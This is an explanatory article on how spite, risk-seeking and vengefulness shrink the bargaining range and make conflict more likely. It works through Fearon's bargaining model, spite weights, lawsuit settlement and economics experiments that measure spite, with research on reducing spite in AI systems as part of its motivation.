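# Conflict-prone preferences: how spite, risk-seeking and aggression towards outsiders make costly conflict more likely

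## What a conflict-prone preference is, and how two sides bargain under the threat of conflict

A conflict-prone preference is one that shrinks the range of outcomes an agent prefers to conflict. Spite is the clearest example. Someone who takes satisfaction in a rival's losses will turn down settlements that a purely self-interested person would accept. A taste for risk, hostility to another group, a desire for revenge or a strong concern for honour can have the same effect. The agents may be people, gangs, companies, states or AI systems, and the conflict may be a war, a lawsuit or a feud.

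The idea of a conflict-prone preference belongs to bargaining theory, the part of economics and political science that studies how two sides divide something when either could fight for it instead. The term comes from *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a study of conflict between artificial general intelligences (AI systems with broadly human capabilities). Most of the theory behind the idea is older and comes from the study of war.

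That theory starts from the puzzle of why sensible parties ever fight if both would do better by settling. Whatever division of territory two states end up with after a war, they could have agreed on it beforehand and kept everything the war destroyed. Similarly, two neighbours who spend more on lawyers than a disputed fence is worth could both have been better off settling.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave this puzzle its standard form. James Fearon, a political scientist, pointed out that two sides who both expect to gain from a war would each gain more by getting the same result without fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from finding that bargain. The usual answer, that each side expected to gain more from the war than it would lose, may well be true but doesn't show this. Fearon put aside irrational leaders and leaders whose soldiers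 and citizens bear the losses for them. He also briefly made an exception for states that "enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake, as a consumption good". Conflict-prone preferences cover much of the range between that exception and the ordinary case.

### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize of 100. They can agree on a split or fight. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, and each pays 20, win or lose.

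For either side, then, fighting is worth half of 100, less 20, which is 30. This is each side's reservation share, the smallest share it would accept instead of fighting. Any split that gives A more than 30 and less than 70 leaves both sides better off than a fight would. These splits make up the bargaining range. The range is 40 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting, because a settlement leaves them 40 more to divide than a fight would.

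In general, if the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is $p$, and the costs of fighting are $c_A$ and $c_B$, then fighting is worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from $p - c_A$ to $p + c_B$. This range exists even when one side is much stronger. With a prize of 100 and costs of 20 each, if A had a 90% chance of winning, A would insist on at least 70, and B would rather hand over everything than fight, because it would expect to lose 10 by fighting. A stronger A gets better terms, but the two sides still have no reason to fight.

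Fearon measures each side's costs of war relative to what is at stake, so a side that values the prize very highly has a small $c$ even if the war would ruin it. Preferences therefore matter even in this basic version of the model, in which neither side is spiteful.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, there is a single true probability that A would win, even if the sides disagree about what it is. Second, the prize can be divided, or the sides can compensate each other in some other way. Third, both sides are risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning that they like a certain 50 at least as much as a coin-flip between 100 and nothing. Risk-averse sides have a wider range of deals that both prefer to fighting, and such deals would exist even if fighting had no costs. A side that enjoys the gamble values the fight at more than its average winnings and holds out for a larger share. Fearon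 thought the third assumption was undemanding. He compared a leader who violates it to a compulsive gambler, doubted that many such leaders had existed, and offered Hitler as a possible exception.

### Three routes to a fight

If there is nearly always a deal that both sides prefer to conflict, something must keep them from reaching it when they fight. Clifton and colleagues identify three such obstacles, two of them from Fearon.

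An informational problem arises when a side's strength or willingness to fight is private and it has reason not to reveal it. Suppose that B's cost of fighting is either 20 or 5, and only B knows which. A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. A soft B (cost 20) will let A have up to 70, but a tough B (cost 5) will let A have only 55. A can ask for 55 and be sure of peace, or ask for 70 and have to fight if B is tough. Fighting is worth 30 to A. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is soft, asking for 70 is worth 58 on average, more than the certain 55, so A will knowingly run a 30 per cent risk of war. Asking B doesn't help, because a soft B would also claim to be tough. Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914, when German leaders gave little weight to Russia's warnings that it would fight; their Secretary of State had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

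A commitment inability problem arises when a side cannot bind itself to a peaceful deal. This can lead to conflict even when neither side is misinformed. If B is about to become much more powerful, it may sincerely want to promise not to exploit its new strength. But A can foresee that B will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong, so A may do best to attack before then.

Miscoordination arises when peaceful solutions exist but each side misjudges what the other will do. The textbook case is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each keeps going because the other seems likely enough to swerve. In bargaining, the danger is that the two sides make incompatible commitments. Suppose A publicly binds itself to accept no less than 65 of the 100, and B binds itself to accept no less than 60. Either demand alone falls within the bargaining range, and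 the other side would have given in to it, but together they add up to 125, which is more than the 100 available.

Fearon's list does not include miscoordination, because he assumes that rational parties will settle on a good peaceful solution when one exists. Clifton and colleagues assume only that each party does what seems best given its own beliefs, and two parties can both do that and still end up in conflict. A reasonable objection comes from Powell (2006), who remarks in *War as a Commitment Problem* that coordination failure explains war only weakly without a theory of why the parties would end up in the bad outcome when a better one was available to both. Clifton and colleagues answer that parties who have to commit before they know what the other has committed to may not have stable mutual expectations.

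The other difference concerns prizes that cannot be divided, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon lists these as a third possible explanation of war, though he finds it the least compelling. Clifton and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, both sides would prefer drawing lots for the holy site to fighting, but the loser would refuse to honour the draw, so the problem is an inability to commit. (Powell argues that this is the problem in all wars over indivisible goods.) In the second, there is no side payment, lottery or other arrangement that both sides would prefer to fighting, so the fight is not inefficient for them and the puzzle doesn't arise.

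### Where preferences come in

Work in Fearon's tradition usually doesn't examine the parties' motives. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, for example, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a possible war between humans and AI systems, and looks for its causes in poor information, shifts of power and failures to coordinate on limits. He sets aside the motives of particular leaders because he thinks nobody can say much about them in advance.

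Other writers think that motives are an important cause of conflict. In an interview with Thought Economics, the economist Christopher Blattman speaks of "intangible incentives": people know that a war is costly but fight anyway to get something that only the war can give them, such as glory or the chance to undo a humiliation. In an article on his book for the Next Big Idea Club, he applies this to Chicago gangs. The leaders he knows don't want gunfights, which are bad for selling drugs, but sometimes a rival has killed somebody's brother, and then they are willing to accept the losses.

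Clifton and colleagues fit such motives into the bargaining model. Conflict-prone preferences, which they first called conflict-seeking preferences, range from mild to extreme. A party with a mild one rejects a few settlements that it would otherwise have accepted. In the two cases they treat as most extreme, no outcome is better than conflict for both sides.

One is pure spite, where an agent behaves as though its only aim were to make another agent as badly off as possible. The other is unforgivingness, where an agent would rather keep punishing its counterpart indefinitely than settle for anything except its preferred outcome. Two unforgiving agents who want different things behave like the pair above who had bound themselves to 65 and 60, except that neither chose its commitment. A single unforgiving agent is less dangerous, because if A will accept nothing below 65 and B is an ordinary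 bargainer, B can still give in. Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* models something similar, a war in which vengeance or ethnic tension leads some combatants to make inflexible demands.

Clifton and colleagues think the extremes are unlikely, and their case for caring about conflict-prone preferences does not depend on them. As long as some bargaining range remains, such preferences make each of the three routes to conflict more dangerous by leaving less room for a mistake, but they are not a fourth route. Two mildly spiteful parties who know everything about each other and can sign binding contracts can still settle, even if the range is very narrow. If both are spiteful enough, no range remains, and they may fight even under those conditions.

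### How spite narrows the range

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. Spite can be general or aimed at a particular group, and vengefulness is spite towards those the agent believes have done wrong. In all these cases, a fight is less bad for the agent than it otherwise would be, because the damage to the other side offsets some of the agent's own losses. Winning is also more attractive, because the other side ends up with less.

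A little algebra shows how much less it hurts. Suppose A's utility is its own share minus $s$ times B's share, where $s$ is A's spite weight. With $s = 0.5$, A would give up 1 unit of its own to cost B 2 units. If A settles for a share $x$, its utility is

$$x - s(1 - x).$$

If A fights, it expects $p - c_A$ for itself and $1 - p - c_B$ for B, so its utility is

$$(p - c_A) - s(1 - p - c_B).$$

Setting the two equal and solving for $x$ gives A's reservation share:

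$$x = p - \frac{c_A - s\,c_B}{1 + s}.$$

The fraction is A's effective cost of conflict, the amount by which its reservation share falls short of its expected winnings. Spite reduces this cost in two ways. First, A subtracts $s$ times B's cost from its own. Second, dividing by $1 + s$ reduces what remains, because every unit that A concedes in a settlement hurts A both as a loss and as B's gain.

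In the standard example, $s = 0.5$ reduces A's effective cost from 20 to $(20 - 10)/1.5$, or about 6.7, and raises A's reservation share from 30 to 43.3. If B is equally spiteful, B also insists on 43.3, and the range narrows from 40 to 13.3. At $s = 1$ on both sides, each insists on 50 and the range vanishes. Each side then cares only about the difference between the two shares, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, and no outcome can be better for both.

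| A's spite weight | B's spite weight | Least A accepts | Most B lets A have | Width of range | Material loss if they fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 43.3 | 70 | 26.7 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 43.3 | 56.7 | 13.3 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 56.7 | 43.3 | none | 40 |

The row with a spite weight of 3 against 0 may look odd. A is so spiteful that it demands more than its expected winnings, and yet there is still room for a deal. This holds generally. With spite weights $s_A$ and $s_B$, the width of the range works out as

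$$\frac{(c_A + c_B)(1 - s_A s_B)}{(1 + s_A)(1 + s_B)},$$

which is positive as long as the product of the two weights is below 1. One spiteful party facing an ordinary one never quite closes the range, however large its spite weight, because B is still willing to buy A off with up to 70. As $s$ grows, A's demand creeps up towards that 70 and gets there only in the limit, where A no longer cares about its own share at all. That limit is pure spite. A then wants B to have as little as possible, B will refuse anything worse than fighting, and there is nothing left to agree on.

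Klumpp and Mialon (2013), in *On Hatred*, use almost the same set-up. Their hater puts a weight $\lambda$ on the opponent's loss and $1 - \lambda$ on its own gain, which is equivalent to a spite weight of $\lambda/(1 - \lambda)$. They find that hatred can give almost any game a strong zero-sum element, even when only one player hates. They also consider a case the formula above ignores, in which A resents B's overall satisfaction, including the satisfaction B gets from A's misfortunes. The result has the same form with a different weight.

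One of their results is that a promise to compensate the victims of hatred will sometimes deter a hater better than a threat of punishment. This follows directly from the reservation share. If A's own cost of fighting rises by 10, an A without spite lowers its demand by 10, but an A with a spite weight of 3 lowers it by only 2.5. If B's cost falls by 10 instead, the spiteful A lowers its demand by 7.5, because fighting now does less harm to B. The two measures are equally effective at a spite weight of $s = 1$.

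As long as some range is left, none of this makes A fight if everyone can see A's preferences and keep their promises, but it does get A a better deal. If the sides always settled in the middle of the range, an A with a spite weight of 0.5 facing an ordinary B would get 56.7 instead of 50. The risk of a fight arises when something is hidden. In the earlier example, A doesn't know whether B's cost is 20 or 5. A self-interested A asks for 70 rather than 55 only if it thinks the chance that B's cost is 20 is above 62.5 per cent. For an A with a spite weight of 0.5, the threshold is 52.6 per cent, because taking an extra 15 from B is now worth 22.5 to A. If the chance is 60 per cent, the self-interested A settles for 55 and avoids a fight, while the spiteful A demands 70 and has a 40 per cent chance of a fight. A narrow range also makes it harder for two parties to choose compatible demands in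 advance.

### Two ways to count the loss

The last column of the table, the material loss, is the same in every row because a fight destroys 40 units of resources whatever the parties' preferences. A's loss of utility does depend on A's preferences. Compared with an even split, fighting lowers a self-interested A's utility by 20 units. For an A with spite weight $s$, the loss is $20 - 20s$, which is 10 at a weight of 0.5 and zero at 1. At a weight of 2 the loss is negative, so two parties who both have that weight would rather fight than split the prize evenly.

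The two measures therefore diverge as spite grows, so it matters which one a definition uses. Clifton and colleagues define costly conflict by the parties' own preferences, as conflict where some other available outcome would have been better for every side. By that definition, moderate spite makes costly conflict more likely, but enough spite on both sides eliminates it, because no peaceful division would then be better for both. The fighting and destruction continue, yet anyone who counted only costly conflict would have to treat extreme mutual hatred as a solution. This is why Clifton and colleagues treat conflict that isn't costly to the parties as a separate danger, which can still do great harm to everyone else. They also concede that their definition does not identify the worst conflicts, since a trivial waste and a catastrophe both count as inefficient.

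Several other models separate what parties want from what they materially receive. Klumpp and Mialon distinguish "material" from "emotional" utility. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) lets preferences over conflict differ from payoffs in resources, and examines which preferences would spread if agents with more resources left more descendants. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, find that selection in small groups of players favours preferences that lead players to reject some peaceful divisions they would accept out of ordinary self-interest.

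### What is not a conflict-prone preference

A party can refuse every reasonable offer without having unusual preferences. If both A and B in the standard example are certain of victory, each values the fight at 80 and demands at least that much, which eliminates the bargaining range just as strong spite would. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure that they would win and saw no need for real concessions, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. A mistaken belief kept the two sides apart, and good evidence about the balance of forces could in principle have corrected it, though such evidence would not change a party's spite weight.

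Other mistaken beliefs resemble spite more closely. Negotiators often commit the fixed-pie error: they overestimate how far their interests conflict, and assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt their own. Such a negotiator looks spiteful because he rejects proposals just because the other side likes them. Showing him that a proposal wouldn't hurt him can reveal the difference, since a mistaken negotiator will then accept it, while a spiteful one still has a reason to refuse, because it helps the other side. Clifton and colleagues worry that an AI system that learns what people want by watching them could mistake this ordinary human error for a desire to do harm.

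Punishment is harder to classify. A party that gives up 20 to make someone who cheated it lose 20 may be vengeful, or may simply want to discourage the next cheat. Macé and colleagues count only vengeful punishment as spite. They want AI systems to be able to punish to deter, and they admit that telling the two motives apart will take conceptual work and better tests. The obvious test is whether the punishment continues when it can no longer deter anyone. By that test, much human revenge looks like a real preference. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review in which Jackson, Choi and Gelfand report that people choose punishments that match the original wrong more than punishments that would prevent the next one, and take revenge in economic games on partners they know they will never meet again.

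The test isn't perfect, though. A party may have resolved to punish every cheat because only a policy without exceptions will deter. It will then punish even a cheat it will never meet again, and may take no pleasure in doing so. A clearer test is how the party would feel if the cheat suffered a misfortune by accident. A vengeful party would be glad, even though the accident would not deter anyone.

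## Spite in lawsuits: why settlement fails when spite is hidden

Tests like these are of little use to a plaintiff who soon has to name a settlement figure. He may know roughly what his chances in court and his legal fees are, but not how much the defendant would enjoy seeing him lose.

Some litigants clearly enjoy harming their opponent. *Spite in Litigation* (Mill and Stäbler, 2023) cites malicious suits between siblings, neighbours, former partners, business rivals and, in one Canadian case, two truck drivers. Lawyers call people who sue mainly to harass someone or run up their costs "vexatious litigants", and Britain publishes a list of people who need a court's permission to start a civil case. But most people who turn down a settlement are not on any list, so the other side has to guess whether they are spiteful.

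### An offer to someone who may be spiteful

Suppose the fight in the standard example (a prize of 100, even chances and costs of 20 each) is a trial, and A makes B a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. By the formula for the reservation share, an ordinary B will accept 30, but a B with a spite weight of 0.5 will accept no less than 43.3. A is self-interested and thinks B is spiteful with probability $q$.

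If A can tell which kind of B it faces, there is no trial. A offers 30 to an ordinary B or 43.3 to a spiteful one, and B accepts. B's spite moves an extra 13.3 from A to B, but neither side spends money on a trial.

If A can't tell, it has to pick one of the two offers. Offering 43.3 guarantees a settlement and leaves A with 56.7. Offering 30 leaves A with 70 if B is ordinary, but if B is spiteful they go to court, where A can expect only 30. On average the low offer is worth

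$$70(1-q) + 30q = 70 - 40q,$$

which is more than 56.7 as long as $q$ is below 1/3. Below that point A gambles on the low offer, and a trial follows whenever B turns out to be spiteful, that is, with probability $q$. Above it, A makes the high offer and there is peace.

The risk of a trial can therefore fall as spite becomes more common. If 30 per cent of possible opponents are spiteful, A offers 30 and the spiteful ones refuse, so 30 per cent of disputes go to court and the average dispute destroys 12 units. If 40 per cent are spiteful, A pays everyone 43.3 to avoid a trial, and nothing is destroyed. Ordinary Bs then get 13.3 more than they would have accepted, because A can't tell them from spiteful ones.

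A proposer who is also spiteful will risk the low offer at higher values of $q$. Suppose A has a spite weight of 0.5 too, so its utility is its own share minus half of B's. It gets 55 if B accepts the low offer, 35 if B accepts the high one, and 15 from a trial. The low offer is worth $55 - 40q$ on average, which is more than 35 as long as $q$ is below 1/2.

For a proposer with any spite weight $s$ up to 2, the threshold is $(1+s)/3$. A spiteful A dislikes both losing the extra 13.3 in the higher offer and seeing B gain it, so raising the offer becomes less attractive as $s$ grows. A refusal of the low offer costs A 40 whatever its spite weight, because B gets 30 on average either way, whether an ordinary B accepts or a spiteful B goes to court. At a weight of 2 the threshold reaches 1, so A makes the higher offer only if it is certain that B is spiteful. Even then A is indifferent, because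 the bargaining range between an A with a weight of 2 and a B with a weight of 0.5 has shrunk to a single point.

| Chance that B is spiteful | Risk of trial, self-interested A | Risk of trial, A with spite weight 0.5 | Risk of trial, A with spite weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with a hidden cost of fighting, asking B whether it is spiteful doesn't help, because an ordinary B gains 13.3 if it passes for spiteful. A spiteful B has no reason to pay for proof, such as by hiring an expensive lawyer early on, because the best offer it could get in return is 43.3, which it likes exactly as much as going to court. Letting A make a second offer doesn't help either, because if A is known to raise its offer after a refusal, ordinary Bs will refuse the first offer too.

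Hidden spite may be harder to deal with in practice than other kinds of private information. Litigants can show each other their evidence before a trial, and courts often require it, but no document can prove how much a litigant hates the other side.

Spite therefore changes who gets what if A can see it, but causes trials if A can't. A spiteful B gets 43.3 if A recognises the spite. If A mistakes B for an ordinary person, B goes to court and averages 30, no more than an ordinary person would have settled for.

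### Spite when the litigants choose what to spend

The example treats the cost of a trial as fixed, but real litigants decide how much to spend. The economists Mill and Stäbler built a model in which spite affects that decision too. The litigants in their model have the kind of preference used here, with a spite weight $s$ between 0 and 1.

Each side chooses how much to spend, up to the value of the prize. The plaintiff's chance of winning depends on both sides' spending and on the merit of the case, $m$, which runs from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (certain). If the plaintiff spends $e_P$ and the defendant $e_D$, the plaintiff wins with probability

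$$\frac{m\,e_P}{m\,e_P + (1-m)\,e_D}.$$

If they spend the same, the plaintiff's chance is simply $m$.

Under the American rule, each side pays its own legal costs, while under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. In practice, the English rule usually caps what the loser owes, but in the model the only cap is the limit on spending. Supporters of the English rule hope it will discourage weak and malicious suits.

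Under the American rule, with a prize of $W$, each side spends

$$m(1-m)(1+s)W.$$

The factor of $1+s$ appears because a spiteful litigant who wins gets the prize and also enjoys keeping it from the other side. In an evenly balanced case over 100 units, two ordinary litigants spend 25 each. Two litigants with a spite weight of 0.5 spend 37.5 each, which raises the total material loss from 50 to 75. Spite therefore increases the losses from fighting here, which it couldn't do in the example with fixed costs.

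The extra spending also gives both sides slightly more reason to settle. If the two spiteful litigants had kept their spending at 25 each, their bargaining range would have been only 16.7 wide. Their higher spending widens it to 25, which is still half the range of 50 for two ordinary litigants.

Under the English rule, a litigant in the model with a strong case spends everything, because the other side will probably pay the bill, and one with a weak enough case spends nothing. An ordinary plaintiff switches from nothing to everything at a merit of 1/3. At that point, with a prize of 10 and an opponent who spends 10, a plaintiff who gives up loses and pays the opponent's 10. A plaintiff who fights has a one-in-three chance of winning 10 and a two-in-three chance of paying 20, which is also an average loss of 10. Spite lowers the switching point to $1/(3(1+s))$, where $s$ is the spite weight,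 or to 2/9 when $s$ is 0.5, so some people with poor cases who would have given up now spend everything they can.

In Mill and Stäbler's model of settlement, both sides name the share they want at the same time. If the two requests fit within the prize, they settle; otherwise they go to court. Spite has two opposing effects on a litigant with a weak case. Spiteful litigants ask for less because they expect to lose at trial and would hate to see the other side win, but they also ask for more because they hate to concede a large share in a settlement. Under the American rule the first effect is stronger, so the model predicts that spiteful people will ask for less when their case is weak and for more when it is strong. For example, with a merit of 0.3 and a prize of 10, the plaintiff's request should fall from 3 to 2 as the spite weight rises from 0 to 0.5. Under the English rule the two effects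 cancel exactly, so spite should make no difference to requests.

In this model, however, litigants always settle, as Stäbler (2024) acknowledges in his doctoral dissertation, *Destructive Behavior in Competitive Settings*. Both litigants have the same spite weight, both know it, and Mill and Stäbler assume that the litigants reach the efficient division. The model therefore describes how known spite affects spending and settlement terms. The experiment was closer to the problem of hidden spite, because the participants were strangers who could not know how spiteful their partners were.

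### What 1,635 people did

Mill and Stäbler recruited 1,635 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in November 2017 and January 2021. The instructions didn't mention courts or lawsuits. Each participant had 10 tokens and competed with an anonymous partner for a prize of 10 more. Participants first decided how much to spend on the contest, under both rules and at five levels of merit from 0.1 to 0.9. Then, for each of the same situations, they decided how much of the prize to request in a settlement. They learned nothing about their partner's choices while deciding, and the experimenters paid them for one random decision. The stakes were small, with median earnings of $2.90.

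Afterwards the participants took two tests of spite. In the first, they made three choices about how much money they and their partner would get. In two of the choices, a participant could cut the partner's payment from 100 to as little as 85 at no cost. In the third, cutting it from 100 to 70 also cut the participant's own payment from 70 to 50, so each unit destroyed cost the participant two-thirds of a unit. The second test was a questionnaire with 17 statements. One was about being willing to take a punch if somebody the participant disliked would receive two, which corresponds to a spite weight of at least 0.5.

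Mill and Stäbler then split the participants at the median score on the first test. The amounts below are in tokens, averaged over the five levels of merit. For the last row, they hypothetically matched people with others from the same half.

| | American rule, less spiteful half | American rule, more spiteful half | English rule, less spiteful half | English rule, more spiteful half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
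| Spending on the contest | 4.24 | 5.55 | 5.50 | 5.80 |
| Settlement request | 4.62 | 5.54 | 4.70 | 5.54 |
| Expected payoff | 3.13 | 1.14 | 2.80 | 0.99 |

The second row matters most for whether people settle. Under the American rule, two people from the less spiteful half together asked for 9.24 tokens on average, which is within the prize of 10. Two people from the more spiteful half asked for 11.08, more than the prize.

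The payoffs give a rough idea of how often this led to a trial. On average, partners who settle get 5 tokens each, and partners who go to court get 5 minus whatever they spend. The payoffs under the American rule imply that a little over half of the less spiteful pairs would have settled, compared with about three in ten of the more spiteful pairs. This estimate ignores any tendency for people who ask for the most to also spend the most, so the true rates could be somewhat different, but the gap is large.

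Stäbler's later analysis also finds that more spiteful participants had lower expected payoffs, whether their partners came from the more spiteful or the less spiteful half. We would expect this from the example, because spite earns a better offer only from someone who can see it, and these participants couldn't see how spiteful their partners were.

Spite raised spending by about 1.3 tokens under the American rule but only about 0.3 under the English rule. This is not much of a point in favour of the English rule, because the less spiteful people spent far more under it, which left less room for spite to raise spending. Under the English rule, spite also lowered expected payoffs mainly for people with weak cases. At a merit of 0.1, the expected payoff was −3.20 in the less spiteful group and −6.31 in the more spiteful one, while at 0.9 the two groups did about equally well. The 2023 paper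 suggests that this might deter malicious suits. The dissertation gives less reason to expect this, because participants with weak cases spent more under the English rule than under the American rule.

### Where the theory went wrong

The more spiteful half of participants asked for more in settlement than the less spiteful half under both rules, and the gap was widest in weak cases. The theory had predicted that spite would change requests only under the American rule, and would lower them in weak cases. Under that rule, at a merit of 0.1, the more spiteful half asked for 4.93 tokens and the less spiteful half asked for 3.46. At a merit of 0.9, they asked for 6.22 and 5.90 respectively. The pattern was almost the same under the English rule.

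Mill and Stäbler's explanation is that people pay too little attention to what will happen if talks fail, which other experiments with simultaneous requests have also found. If participants hardly think about the trial, they won't ask for less out of fear of losing it, but they will still dislike conceding anything to the other side. The model's assumption that both litigants are equally spiteful may also be part of the explanation, since participants had no reason to think that their partners were exactly as spiteful as they were. In an evenly balanced case, the model predicts an even split at every level of spite, provided both sides are equally spiteful. If only one side is spiteful, only that side's reservation share rises, so it can hold out for more than half.

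Litigants also spent far more than the theory predicts. Under the American rule, ordinary litigants should have spent an average of 1.7 tokens across the five levels of merit, and even those with a spite weight close to 1 only about 3.4. The less spiteful half spent 4.24. Something other than spite must account for most of the overspending, perhaps a wish to win for its own sake or a fear of regretting a narrow loss. Under the English rule, spending rose gradually with merit instead of jumping from nothing to everything as predicted.

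It is also not certain that spite caused the differences between the two halves. Mill and Stäbler acknowledge this, since they compared people who differed in spite and did not change how spiteful anyone was. They had some participants play against a computer, which should have removed any reason to be spiteful, but they report that this manipulation was too weak to work. Had it worked, a drop in spending against the computer would have been the most direct evidence that spite was responsible.

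Inattention is another possible explanation. The first spite test counts any departure from the most generous option as spite, so someone who clicks at random will look spiteful. Such a person will also respond less to the merit of the case, as the more spiteful half did. But random clicking would give average requests of about 5, and the more spiteful half asked for over 5.5. The results were also similar in 2021, when participants had to answer every comprehension question correctly before continuing. Inattention could have exaggerated the effect, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

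If spite does matter, it should be more common in actual trials than it was in the experiment. Mill and Stäbler had everyone choose a level of spending, whether or not they would have settled, so that the comparison wouldn't depend on who ended up in court. Outside the laboratory, only disputes that don't settle go to trial. In the example with $q$ at 30 per cent, every case that reaches trial has a spiteful defendant.

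The study still doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. The revised version is a chapter of Stäbler's dissertation, and a June 2026 list of the Mill group's publications in MADOC, the University of Mannheim's repository, contains no journal version.

### How common spite is

Whether A should gamble depends on $q$. Economists have tried to measure something like $q$ by giving people the chance to destroy each other's money, and their estimates range from about a tenth of people to well over half.

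The high end comes from Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* They put 116 people in groups of four, let them win money by betting, and arbitrarily gave two people in each group extra money. Everyone could then pay between 2 and 25 pence for each pound of the others' money they wanted to destroy. Of the participants, 62.5 per cent did so, and the average participant had nearly half of their earnings destroyed. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to stop nearly all of this destruction.

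The participants mostly burned the money of the richest people in their group, and those who had received no gift targeted the gift money in particular. Those who had received a gift seem to have expected this and retaliated in advance. One of them, certain of being "fried", reported burning the others' money first.

Destroying undeserved gains is different from enjoying other people's losses in general. But a B who only resents unfair advantages might still refuse an offer of 30, as a spiteful B would, because it leaves A with 70. The motive matters more for what A should do next. Someone who objects to unfairness will accept an even split, and may accept an uneven one if A can show that it deserves more, whereas a sufficiently spiteful person will refuse both.

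In these games, burning someone's money because you expect them to burn yours doesn't protect you, since they can burn yours at the same moment. In a game played only once, it can't teach anyone a lesson either. By the definitions used here, this pre-emptive retaliation is closer to vengefulness than to self-defence, although it responds to a wrong that hasn't happened yet. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed most of the reason for it by carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, so nobody who got to burn money could lose money in return. Almost half of the participants still burned money, and they destroyed about 23 per cent of the others' earnings.

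Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove unfairness as a motive as well. They paid 40 Dutch students to rate magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost and for no gain. When the partner could see exactly what the student had done, students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions. This rose to 39.4 per cent in a version where chance also destroyed some of everyone's earnings, so the partner usually couldn't tell how much of the loss was deliberate. Students' own earnings made no noticeable difference, which counts against envy as an explanation.

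The gap between those two figures shows that people hid their spite when the victim could identify it, so anyone in A's position who judges people by their open behaviour will tend to underestimate how spiteful they are. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) found something similar when people had to pay to destroy someone else's money. They destroyed more when chance might have destroyed the money anyway. Abbink and Herrmann interpret this as a sign that nastiness has a lower moral cost when the outcome isn't entirely the person's own doing.

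Rates of destruction are much lower when destroying money is costly and the game is played only once. In *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* (2022), 10.5 per cent of 172 participants paid to destroy a stranger's money, a rate in line with Abbink and Herrmann's. On average, participants expected about 23 per cent of partners to do so. If litigants overestimate spite to the same degree, this could lead them to make more generous offers, but it could also give them a reason to harm the other side first.

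Strangers may be the wrong people to study, however, since many lawsuits are between people who already dislike each other. In *A behavioral measure for spite* (2026), Romanowich, Wilson and colleagues asked participants to choose between rewards for themselves and losses for someone they disliked. In the first experiment, more than half gave up some of their own reward at least once to hurt that person, and they did this less to people they felt more distant from. The rewards were hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing real by being spiteful.

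Destruction also varies between places. The review *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* reports more of it in Namibia than in Ukraine, and more in the dry parts of Namibia than in the wetter ones, so no single value of $q$ can be right for every population.

| Experiment | Cost of destroying money | How often people did it |
|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and Oswald | 2 to 25 per cent of the amount destroyed | 62.5% of people |
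| Zizzo, one player's decisions count | Some of one's own money | Almost 50% of people |
| Abbink and Sadrieh, victim can't be sure | Nothing | 39.4% of decisions |
| Abbink and Sadrieh, victim can tell | Nothing | 8.5% of decisions |
| *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* | Some of one's own money | 10.5% of people |
| Romanowich and colleagues, disliked person | Some of one's own hypothetical reward | Over 50% of people, at least once |

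### Do the games invite destruction?

An obvious objection is that the participants had little else to do. When the main feature on people's screens is a way to destroy other people's money, they may well use it out of boredom or because they assume the experimenter wants them to.

The objection has some force against Zizzo and Oswald's experiment. They used neutral language ("eliminate" instead of "burn") and never told anyone to destroy anything, but they did encourage people to practise with the screen, for at least ten minutes in the spoken version of the instructions. The proportion of people who burned money also didn't depend on the price. Someone with a spite weight of $s$ should burn only when the price of destroying one unit is below $s$, so a higher price should put some people off. Zizzo and Oswald call this an anomaly that no existing model explains, but people who burned money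 because the game seemed to be about burning would do so whatever the price. Still, confusion can't be the main reason, because 58 per cent burned money even among those who had heard an extra explanation and seemed to understand the game.

With this objection in mind, Abbink and Sadrieh made destruction a brief interruption to the main task of rating advertisements. Students did equally dull work and had the same opportunity to destroy money in both versions of the experiment, but they destroyed it more than four times as often when they could hide it. Boredom alone would have produced similar rates. However, the version with random losses might have made destruction seem a normal part of the game, which could explain some of the gap.

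Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, looked for spite in an auction experiment they had designed to study prices. Every participant had to submit a final bid, and those who no longer wanted to win could use it to push up the winner's price at no cost to themselves. Most of these bids did either no harm or as much as possible. Of 45 participants, 5 did the maximum harm at every opportunity and 6 never did any. If the others had not cared what they bid, their bids should have been spread evenly between these extremes. The split suggests that dividing people into ordinary and spiteful, as the example does, isn't too crude a simplification.

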